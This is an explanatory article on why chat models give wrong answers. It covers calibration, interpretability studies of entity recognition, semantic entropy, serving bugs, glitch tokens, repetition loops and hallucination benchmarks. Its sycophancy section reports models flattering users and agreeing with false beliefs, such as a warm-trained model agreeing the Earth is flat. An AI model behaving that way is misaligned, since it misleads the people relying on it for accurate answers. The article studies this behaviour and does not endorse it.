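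Reinforcement learning has a different objective, which can make a model more accurate while damaging its calibration. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 60% and another 40%, and these are the true chances that each is right. If the software samples from those probabilities, the model is right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. If it always gives the likelier answer, it is right 60% of the time. A reward for right answers therefore favours giving the likelier answer every time. In the extreme case, the model gives the same reply however many times a user asks, as though it were certain, and that reply is wrong on 40% of such questions.

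*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) cites three studies from 2023 and 2024 in which leading models' stated confidence often didn't match their accuracy. Developers can train models directly to state their confidence accurately, for example by rewarding them when they do, but ordinary training for conversation doesn't guarantee that they will.

### Signals for familiar and unfamiliar names

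A model's internal state can contain a sign that it lacks a fact, even if the answer doesn't show it. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues looked for such signs in Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Then they used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks the long list of numbers inside a model into "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features correspond to a recognisable concept.

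Across all four subjects, some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. One of the unknown-name features was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men", distorted names of a famous player and a famous film. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened this feature in Gemma 2 2B, the smallest of the models, the model declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a well-known player. When they strengthened a known-name feature instead, the model invented facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the larger models.

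In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced a fuller mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When given the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with no chat formatting, the model continued with "pickleball". When asked the question as a chat assistant, it apologised and declined to guess. The researchers found that chat formatting by itself activates a group of "can't answer" features, so the model declines by default. An unfamiliar name activates these features further. A familiar one, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known answer" features that suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model replies "Basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named sports more or less at random, including chess.

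This mechanism can fail when a model recognises a name but lacks the particular fact. When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that other people wrote. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it replied that it couldn't name one with confidence. Karpathy's name had weakly activated some of the "known answer" features, which held back the default response of declining, so the model gave a plausible title. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, it declined.

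An author's name can appear often enough in the training text for the model to recognize it, even if the model has no dependable record of what that author wrote. This may account for some of the invented references that the singleton rate does not explain.

*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) tested how well a panel of models recognised people's names. Some models mostly declined when they didn't recognise a name, while others always produced a confident-looking biography.

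Later work has confirmed that the signals exist but cast doubt on how much they control. The Anthropic researchers had already noticed that they needed interventions much stronger than the features' natural activity, and concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) reproduced Ferrando and colleagues' effect in Gemma 2 2B, where a strong push on the unknown-name feature raised abstentions from 33% to 79% on 400 questions about unknown names. But when they set the feature to a value near the top of its natural range, abstentions rose by only 1.5 percentage points, too little to distinguish from no change.

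Che and Li also used pairs of names for the same thing, such as the video game Battlefield Play4Free and its abbreviation, BFP4F. Accuracy was 11.2 points higher on questions with the common name than on questions with the rare one. When they took the model's whole internal state at the name in the common-name question and copied it into the rare-name question, they recovered 10.6 of those points. Copying only the known-name feature recovered none. So the useful information was in the model, but mostly outside that feature.

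So a feature can track whether a name is familiar without doing much to make the model answer or decline. Che and Li tested single features in Gemma, whereas the Anthropic account concerns groups of features in Claude, so their result weakens that account but doesn't refute it.

Recognising a name is also different from having the right fact about it. Cheang and colleagues put 12,293 factual questions to two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B. For each wrong answer, they blocked the route by which information about the subject's name reaches the answer and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Most wrong answers depended little on the name, like a birthplace guessed for an obscure person. Others depended on it more than the average correct answer did. For example, "Barack Obama" and "Chicago" often appear together, so a model may give Chicago as his birthplace instead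 of Honolulu. (As an example of the same association leading to a correct answer, the paper has Obama studying in Chicago. In fact he taught there.)

Cheang and colleagues found that existing detectors worked well on LLaMA's unconnected guesses, scoring 0.86 to 0.93 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, but scored only 0.48 to 0.69 on errors caused by a strong association. Similarly, a model could learn through training to decline 82% of the questions that had led to unconnected guesses, but only 33% of those that had led to association errors.

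Association errors, the hardest to detect from the model's internal states, made up about 16% of all LLaMA's errors but about 29% of its errors on the subjects with the most Wikipedia page views. People probably ask most about such well-known subjects.

### Measuring disagreement between answers

The semantic entropy detector of Farquhar and colleagues, which samples several answers and groups them by meaning, doesn't depend on finding the right feature or on what the model states about its own confidence. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other. If p is the share of answers in a group, the entropy is

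H = −Σ p ln p

summed over the groups. It is zero when every answer means the same thing, and it rises as the answers spread over more groups.

Suppose that of ten answers about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, six are KRAS G12C, three are G12D and one is another variant. The entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90. The table compares this with three other imaginary sets of ten answers.

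| Question | Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Which country's national music is fado? | Portugal ten times, in various wordings | 0 |
| What is the target of sotorasib? | Groups of six, three and one | 0.90 |
| What does the protein STARD10 do? | Ten different functions | 2.30 |
| What is the capital of Australia? | Sydney ten times | 0 |

Grouping by meaning matters because a model can phrase "Portugal" in ten ways. If each wording counted as a separate answer, the fado question would score 2.30, the same as ten conflicting accounts of a protein. In Farquhar and colleagues' tests on older models, a simpler entropy based on wording scored 0.69 at detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.79 for semantic entropy.

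The method misses the repeated mistake in the last row. Because the ten answers agree, it scores 0, the same as the correct answer about fado. Reinforcement learning can cause the method to miss more mistakes if it leads a model to give its most likely answer every time, as in the 60% example. A strong association, like the one between Obama and Chicago, may also produce the same wrong answer on every attempt.

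The method also produces false alarms. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some answers gave 1998 while others gave 1 October 1998. The full date implies the year, but not vice versa, so the method put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as a probable error.

To check long answers, Farquhar and colleagues split biographies written by GPT-4 into separate claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. This avoids mistaking a change in the order of topics for uncertainty about the facts, but the software has to generate many more answers.

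### How training for approval favours agreement

A model can also have the right answer but give a wrong one because the user seems to want it. This tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy is called sycophancy. Training on human ratings can encourage it if raters prefer agreement to correction, and can encourage assured answers if they prefer confident replies to hesitant ones.

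In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o, then the default model for many ChatGPT users, excessively sycophantic. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) recounts that OpenAI traced the problem to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new reward had weakened the main one, which had kept sycophancy in check.

Training a model to sound friendly can reduce its accuracy, even when the training doesn't reward approval. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took 3,667 model replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them more warmly, with instructions to preserve their meaning and factual accuracy. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies, and compared each with its original version on general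 knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

The original models answered 4% to 35% of questions incorrectly, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The largest increase was 8.6 points, on the medical questions. The researchers then added personal remarks or mistaken beliefs to the same questions.

| What the user adds to the question | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
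|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration for or deference to the model | 5.2 |
| A false belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These figures come from separate statistical analyses, so small differences between rows mean little. The large increases for sadness and false beliefs matter more, because a standard test contains neither. In one of the paper's examples, a user feels down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm model offers sympathy and agrees.

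To check whether any retraining would have had the same effect, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. So it seems that most of the warm models could still give correct answers but had become less likely to do so when answering a person. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, produced a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

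This is good evidence that developers can't treat tone and accuracy as independent. It is less direct evidence about human ratings, because the models learned by imitation. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that raters may reward warmth over correctness, but also that people often have to choose between kindness and candour in conversation, so a model that imitates their kindness also learns to be less candid. The models they tested are no longer current, and commercial developers may use more elaborate training that avoids some of the loss of accuracy.

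Bo and colleagues tested how a chatbot's sycophancy affects the user's own work. They asked 24 undergraduates to fix two faulty machine-learning programs, one with a sycophantic chatbot and the other with a less sycophantic one. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and received a list of the student's apparent misconceptions. The only difference was that the sycophantic chatbot had instructions to support the student's beliefs.

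Students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement in their program's score with the less sycophantic chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one, a result statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. They relied on both chatbots to a similar degree, but acted on wrong or irrelevant advice more often when the chatbot agreed with them. Even so, they rated the two as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% reported no difference between them.

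The experiment was small, and results varied widely among students. Bo and colleagues also built the sycophantic chatbot to agree, so the size of the effect doesn't carry over to ordinary chatbots. Still, the experiment suggests that users can't count on noticing sycophancy. Warning them may not be enough either. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that warnings lowered people's trust in a sycophantic chatbot without reliably reducing its effect on their judgement.

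In pilot sessions, Bo and colleagues found that the two chatbots behaved much alike when students asked an open question, such as what was wrong with the code, but differed when students included their own theory, because the sycophantic chatbot then had something to agree with. A user who wants to know whether a theory is right is therefore safer asking the question first without mentioning the theory.

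## Why do chat models sometimes produce nonsense or fail easy questions?

Gibberish usually has little to do with a model's knowledge. A model is a large set of numbers, and a provider needs other software to generate text from it. That software sends each request to a server, does the arithmetic on specialised chips and samples the tokens that make up the reply. A fault in any of these steps can spoil the answers even when the model itself hasn't changed.

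### Faults in the software that runs the model

On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began answering users with nonexistent words and incomplete sentences, according to Inquirer Technology's *ChatGPT cranks out gibberish for hours* (2024). One sample in ITPro's *ChatGPT has gone haywire, and nobody knows why* includes the phrase "keep the line as if AI in the room". The problem seemed to affect only GPT-4, then ChatGPT's most powerful model.

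OpenAI's incident report *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) traces the nonsensical responses to the step that chooses tokens. Each token in a model's vocabulary has a number, and an update intended to improve the user experience introduced a bug that made the software choose slightly wrong numbers. The programs that do the model's arithmetic gave incorrect results on certain configurations of graphics chips. Each token becomes part of the text that the model continues, so a few wrong ones can disrupt the rest of the response.

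User reports revealed the problem. OpenAI posted at 11:40 pm that it was investigating, and seven minutes later that it had identified the issue. It said ChatGPT was back to normal at 7:14 the next morning, about seven and a half hours after the first notice.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes in unusual detail the faults that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025. The faults took weeks to diagnose because three of them overlapped.

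| Fault | What users saw | What failed | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests, from 5 August | Worse answers from Claude Sonnet 4 | Some short requests went to servers set up for very long ones | Corrected routing from 4 September |
| Corrupted output, from 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious syntax errors in code | Misconfigured servers gave high probabilities to tokens that didn't fit | Rollback on 2 September |
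| Lost tokens, from late August | Erratic quality from Claude Haiku 3.5 and possibly two other models | The step that finds the likeliest tokens sometimes dropped the top one | Rollbacks from 4 September, then a more exact method |

The bug that lost tokens had the longest history. Before drawing a token, Anthropic's software keeps only the most likely ones, up to a combined probability of typically 99% or 99.9%. To do this, it has to sort the tokens by probability across many chips. In December 2024, Anthropic found that the software occasionally dropped the most likely token when the temperature was zero. Some operations used 16-bit numbers and others used more precise 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens first. For example, in a 16-bit format of the kind Anthropic used, 0.4000 and 0.4005 both round to about 0.4004, so two tokens with those probabilities would be tied.

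In August 2025, Anthropic's engineers rewrote the code and removed an earlier workaround for one bug, believing they had fixed its cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a different bug in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and whether the bug appeared could also depend on whether debugging tools were on.

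A fault like this can produce a plausible wrong answer instead of gibberish. If the software lost "Canberra" in the example of Australia's capital, it would write "Sydney" every time, even though the model gave "Canberra" a higher probability. A user could not tell this from an ordinary hallucination.

Anthropic's usual tests did not detect the degradation users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. At first, the misrouting affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread traffic across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Complaints rose sharply on the day of the change, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect the two. Follow-up messages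 tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users got a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

### Tokens the model barely saw in training

Other faults are in the model itself. A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, builds its vocabulary by repeatedly merging short pieces that often occur together. The model then learns a list of numbers, called an embedding, to represent each token. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) explains that a few tokens appear so rarely in the training text that the model never learns stable embeddings for them. When one of these "glitch tokens" appears in a prompt, the model may respond as if the user had typed something else.

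*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model asked about "fort awesome", with a space, correctly described a library of icons. Without the space, the name became a single glitch token, and the model described a game about building forts. Another glitch token in the paper is "rastructure", which the tokenizer uses as a step towards "Infrastructure". The tokenizer normally goes on to form the longer token, so the fragment probably rarely reaches the model by itself.

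Glitch tokens still occur. Tang and colleagues cite reports of them in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. In their own tests on open models, they classed 17% of Llama 3.1 8B's vocabulary and 12% of Qwen3.8-27B's as glitch tokens. These figures overstate the danger, because a token counted as a glitch if the model made a mistake in repeating it, spelling it or counting its characters, and a model can miscount the letters in a word it otherwise handles well.

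Tang and colleagues first tried to repair glitch tokens by stopping the tokenizer from forming them. This fixed 37% of the glitch tokens in Llama and 41% in Qwen, but it also broke 10% and 6% of the normal tokens, because many of those are built from the deleted ones. Since normal tokens are far more numerous, both models ended up with more faulty tokens than before. The method they propose instead leaves the tokenizer unchanged and replaces each known glitch token with an equivalent series of normal ones just before the text reaches the model. Across ten open models, it fixed 85% of glitch tokens without breaking any normal ones.

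### Repetition loops

A model can also get stuck repeating the same text. This old problem has returned in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave open reasoning models problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics contest, and counted a response as looping if it contained the same run of 30 tokens at least 20 times. At a temperature of zero, a 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 76% of its responses and a related 32-billion-parameter model in 37%.

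One proposed explanation for why models repeat themselves is that the right step can be harder to learn than a useless one. Suppose that at some point in a proof, the training text makes progress 70% of the time and restates an earlier fact 30% of the time. A model that can't tell the right next step from four other plausible ones will divide the 70% among all five, giving each 14%. Restating the fact keeps its 30% and becomes the most likely choice, so the software chooses it at a temperature of zero. That leaves the model at much the same point in the proof, where restating the fact is again the most likely choice.

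If the software samples from these probabilities instead, ten restatements in a row will occur only about six times in a million. But the model still takes the right step only 14% of the time, when it should be 70%. This is why Pipis and colleagues call a higher temperature a stopgap. In their tests, a higher temperature removed most of the looping, but the smaller models still wrote much longer answers than the larger model they had learned from.

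Once a loop has begun, it tends to strengthen, because the model's confidence in continuing the repetition grows with each round. *LoopGuard* (2026) describes the resulting state as difficult to escape. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) cites work that attributes repetition partly to induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and make whatever followed it more likely. This helps the model repeat a name correctly, but in a loop the earlier occurrence is part of the repetition, so induction heads make another round more likely.

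Researchers disagree about whether repetition comes from repetition in the training text or from the trained network. According to *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026), nobody had settled the matter by measuring a broad set of independently trained models in the same way. Results from Pipis and colleagues suggest that the training text is not the whole explanation. One small model looped in 30% of its responses at a temperature of zero, while the larger model it had learned to imitate looped in only 4%.

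Those rates don't carry over to the leading commercial models, which are generally much larger than the ones in the study. Larger models looped less, and several models trained to follow instructions without long reasoning hardly looped at all. But most of the models looped more on harder problems, so a model that never loops on easy questions may still loop on difficult ones.

### Fluent explanations of something false

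Nonsense can also be grammatical and well organised. Scientific American's *AI Platforms like ChatGPT Are Easy to Use but Also Potentially Dangerous*, an opinion piece from ChatGPT's early days, includes an example in which ChatGPT was asked why crushed porcelain is good in breast milk. It replied that "porcelain can help to balance the nutritional content of the milk". The tokens and servers were working normally. People rarely ask why something is true unless it is, so in most of a model's training text, an explanation follows the question.

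Current models still sometimes accept a false premise or solve the familiar version of a puzzle whose details have changed, though it is hard to say how often. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on questions that most people find easy. These two mistakes accounted for about 8% of the wrong answers. This is a share of errors, so it doesn't show how often models fail when a question contains a false premise.

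People fall for false premises too. When Kelly and colleagues asked four human testers about an event that never happened, three named a real treaty. A user who isn't sure of a premise can avoid the problem by asking whether it is true before asking why.

### Getting easy questions right every time

Models that help solve famous problems in mathematics can still miscount the coffee mugs in a picture. Most benchmarks, including factual ones, report how often a model is right on average, which hides how often it makes a mistake in a long run of easy tasks. If a model has a 99% chance of answering each question correctly and its errors are independent, its chance of answering 100 in a row correctly is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To have a 95% chance of answering all 100 correctly, it would need about a 99.95% chance on each.

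Humanity's First Exam, which Kelly and colleagues built at Google, measures this kind of consistency. Its 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change details such as names or layout but require the same skill. More than half of the questions include an image. The researchers kept a family only if at least three of four people had solved its original question without tools. Solving typically took about a minute.

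Each model answered every question six times without tools. The main score for a family of four questions is the probability that four answers drawn at random from the six for each question, 16 in all, are all correct. A single mistake lowers this score sharply. A model that gets 23 of the 24 answers right scores only one-third, because only 5 of the 15 ways to choose four answers to the question it missed once avoid the mistake.

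| Model | Single answers correct | All 16 correct | All 16 correct if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score, 92.4%. The last column raises each model's single-answer accuracy to the sixteenth power. The real scores are higher than those figures because errors cluster on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra was right in 97.8% of single answers and answered 97.5% of questions correctly four times in a row, so nearly all its errors came from questions it got wrong almost every time. Asking it again would seldom have exposed the mistake. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions they always failed and half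 from questions they sometimes got right.

Rewording a question can expose more failures. When one of the 12 best models failed any question in a family, it usually failed only one and answered the other three correctly all six times. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. A tester who tried only the original wording could easily have concluded that the models had the skill.

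Visual errors caused about 73% of the wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions or miscounted objects. Extra reasoning helped little with these. When Kelly and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its score rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on vision tasks. Weaker models also made mistakes in simple text procedures. In 42 of these cases, the model worked out the correct result and then wrote a different final answer, a contradiction that a reader could catch by comparing the two.

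The scores are a poor guide to everyday error rates because the researchers chose questions that at least one model had answered incorrectly while they were writing the exam. People also compare less favorably with the models than the exam's name suggests. Human testers answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, which is below GPT-6.2 Astra's average for single answers, and they were not required to give 16 correct answers in a row.

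### Why one test before launch is not enough

A deployer could have tested Claude Sonnet 4 thoroughly on 4 August 2025 and found nothing wrong, because the misrouting began the next day. Even a test in the following weeks might have missed it, because with 0.8% of requests affected, there was about a 45% chance that 100 independent test questions would all reach the right servers. A later change to how traffic was handled made the problem much worse, and a deployer wouldn't normally hear about such a change.

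After the incidents, Anthropic said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve its users, and it added a check for unexpected characters before new software is released. Deployers can do something similar by keeping a fixed set of questions from their own work, each worded several ways, and running it repeatedly after launch. The set has to be large if one wrong answer in a hundred matters, because a model that errs at random on 1% of questions will still answer every question correctly on a 100-question test more than a third of the time.

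## How often do chat models give wrong answers now?

Chat models have no single error rate. Published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5 family, which dates from August 2025, range from about 1% to 81%. The table's figures for LongFact, SimpleQA and HalluHard come from *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), and the last comes from *AA-Omniscience*.

| Test | Task | Web search | GPT-5's figure | Share of what |
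|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | Long answers on well-documented topics | No | About 1% | Claims in the answers |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | Yes | 4.9% | All questions, wrong or unanswered |
| HalluHard | Conversations on law, research, medicine and coding | No | 64.8% | Claims, or whole answers in coding |
| AA-Omniscience | Short, hard questions from professional fields | No | 81% | Questions it did not get right |

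These figures are compatible. LongFact's questions are about subjects that the web covers thoroughly, and a model with a search engine can look up most of SimpleQA's answers. HalluHard requires specialised detail, which is checked against the sources the model cites. AA-Omniscience is also hard, but its 81% is a share of only the questions that GPT-5 did not answer correctly. GPT-5 answered about 49% of all the questions wrongly.

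### What the hallucination rate counts

In AA-Omniscience, a second model grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8. An answer of 25 is partially correct, 28.0 is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of answers with each of those grades, then the definitions in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* are

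accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly, rather than partially or not at all.

In a simplified example with no partial answers, two models each get 50 out of 100 questions right, but one has a hallucination rate of 4% and the other 86%.

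| | Model with a 4% rate | Model with an 86% rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong answers | 2 | 43 |
| Abstentions | 48 | 7 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 2% | 43% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions answered | 4% | 46% |

The two models have the same accuracy, but one gives over twenty times as many false answers. The number of wrong answers per hundred questions is the hallucination rate multiplied by the number of those questions the model didn't get right, so a hallucination rate of 86% doesn't mean that 86% of the model's answers are wrong.

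A low hallucination rate can also make a model that knows little look better than it is. In November 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had one of the lower hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience, 26%, but its accuracy was only 16%. It therefore gave about 22 wrong answers and 16 right ones per hundred questions.

In AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis gives the models no tools and tells them to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. In the SimpleQA experiment by Kalai and colleagues, one line of instructions about how the test awarded credit nearly quadrupled GPT-5-mini's wrong answers. Chatbot users rarely tell the model it can abstain, so they may see more guessing than AA-Omniscience measures.

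### Scores in late 2026

Artificial Analysis introduced version 1.1 of the test in October 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, it has 3,000 questions, down from 6,000 in the original, and each model answers them once. Across 86 models, net scores on the public questions were on average within 0.2 points of those on the private ones, so the models don't seem to have gained much by memorising the public set.

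| Model and reasoning setting | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | About 57% | 12 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | Between about 65% and 79% | 59% | 12 to 21 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | About 65% | 50% | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | 4 or 5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | 2 |

Some of these numbers are calculated from others. The net score is accuracy minus the percentage of wrong answers, so Fable 5.2's accuracy of 79% and net score of 67 imply 12 wrong answers per hundred questions. Its hallucination rate is those 12 as a share of the 21 questions it didn't answer correctly, or 57%, although rounding in the published scores means the true rate could be from 51% to 63%. Opus 5.5's accuracy is calculated the same way from its net score of 48 and its hallucination rate of 50%. Artificial Analysis'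 *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's hallucination rate and ranks its accuracy second only to Fable 5.2's, so its accuracy is between those of the two Claude models.

The hallucination rate also depends on the reasoning setting. Carbon's is 4% at medium effort, the lowest of any model on the test, and 11% at high effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Only selected users had access to Carbon when Artificial Analysis published that result, so these rates don't describe what most people were getting from Gemini.

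Fable 5.2 gives 21 more right answers per hundred questions than Carbon at high effort, but also seven or eight more wrong ones. It is the better choice if a wrong answer does less than about 2.7 times as much harm as a right answer does good. Above that ratio, Carbon is better. In the scoring scheme that Kalai and colleagues proposed, this break-even ratio corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 73%.

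Scores on the original questions show how the leading models changed over the previous year.

| Model and reasoning setting | Date of score | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | November 2025 | 39% | 81% | 49 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | April 2026 | 57% | 86% | 37 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | September 2026 | 67% | 73% | 24 |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | September 2026 | 63% | 51% | 19 |
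| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | September 2026 | 50% | 15% | 8 |

GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model in an April 2026 snapshot from Artificial Analysis. GPT-5.5's hallucination rate comes from a newsletter by karozieminski, which also gives rates of 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. The September figures for Argon and GPT-6 Astra come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

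From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, the hallucination rate rose while the number of wrong answers fell by a quarter. The newer model answered more questions correctly, so it had fewer left to guess at, but it guessed at a slightly larger share of them. Anthropic's models also became more accurate without becoming more cautious. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* gives Opus 5 a hallucination rate of 50% at its launch in July 2026, compared with 36% for Opus 4.7. Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of questions correctly, compared with 65.4% for Fable 5, but Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it also attempted more of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, and the two models' net scores were level.

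Small changes in these scores may have nothing to do with the models. The Decoder reported a hallucination rate of 55% for Fable 5 when it launched in June. By September, Artificial Analysis was reporting 63.6% for the same model. Artificial Analysis (2026) had updated several of its tests on 6 August, including this one, and improved their grading.

Comparisons between the original test and version 1.1 are riskier still. Artificial Analysis removed questions that models had largely mastered, and warns that most models score lower as a result. Removing a question that a model answers correctly lowers the model's accuracy but can't change its hallucination rate, which excludes correct answers. GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate fits this, at 51% before the change and 50% after. But Argon's fell from 15% to 4%, so something besides the loss of easy questions must have affected it. Comparing Carbon's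 11% with GPT-5.5's 86% would therefore attribute some of the new test's effects to the newer model.

### Long answers with sources

HalluHard tests chat models in a way that many people use them, which is to get several paragraphs on a subject and then ask for more. Its 950 opening questions cover legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and coding. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation contains three answers. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

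For law, research and medicine, an automated judge picks out individual claims, finds the cited sources and reads their full text, including PDFs. A claim counts as a hallucination if the reference is wrong or the source doesn't support the claim. The hallucination rate is the share of checkable claims that fail. For coding, the judge reads the whole answer and looks for packages or functions that don't exist. The coding rate is the share of answers that contain at least one.

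In one example, a model cited the SimpleQA paper for the claim that SimpleQA's questions cover time-sensitive knowledge. In fact, the paper requires every question to have an answer that doesn't change over time. Checking only that the paper exists would not have caught this error.

| Subject | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
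| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medicine | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Coding | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Web search halved Opus 4.5's average error rate and cut GPT-5.2-thinking's by more than a quarter. But the rate rose slightly for GPT-5.2-thinking in law and for Opus 4.5 in coding.

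Search prevented false references much more effectively than it prevented false descriptions of real sources. On the research questions, it reduced the share of GPT-5.2-thinking's claims with a bad reference from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the share with content that the source didn't support fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. For Opus 4.5, bad references fell from 38.6% to 7.0% and unsupported content from 83.9% to 29.5%. Fan and colleagues point out that many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open directly from search results. A model could therefore find the right paper without reading the passage it needed.

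*Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* describes a February 2026 test of search-equipped models on BBC News stories. It reports that search can also fail when a wrong name in the user's question misleads the model, when the search returns a document without the necessary facts, or when the model misreads a document in a language it handles poorly.

Scores on Google's FACTS benchmark are also much higher with search. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that GPT-5 scored 55.8% from memory and 77.7% with search, while Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% and 73.2%. The two parts of the benchmark use different questions, so the gaps don't isolate the effect of search. Even with search, both models missed more than a fifth of the questions.

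HalluHard's rates overstate how often the models said something false, because a true statement counts as a hallucination if the model attaches it to the wrong source. That standard makes sense for a lawyer who has to cite the source, but is stricter than most users need. The automated judge also makes mistakes. In a check of only ten answers, it agreed with human annotators on 87.9% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, while the two annotators agreed with each other on 92.5%. Differences of a few points between models therefore mean little.

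Neither model in the table is current. In both the GPT and Claude families, the more capable models had lower average rates, so today's models probably do better on the same questions. It is unclear how much better, since AA-Omniscience doesn't test long answers or citations.

In law, research and medicine, the hallucination rate tended to rise with each turn of a conversation. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared in later ones, because the model continues a text that already contains its own mistakes. A user can remove those mistakes by starting a new conversation. In coding, the rate tended to fall, apparently because the follow-up questions narrowed from building a whole program to fixing one part of it.

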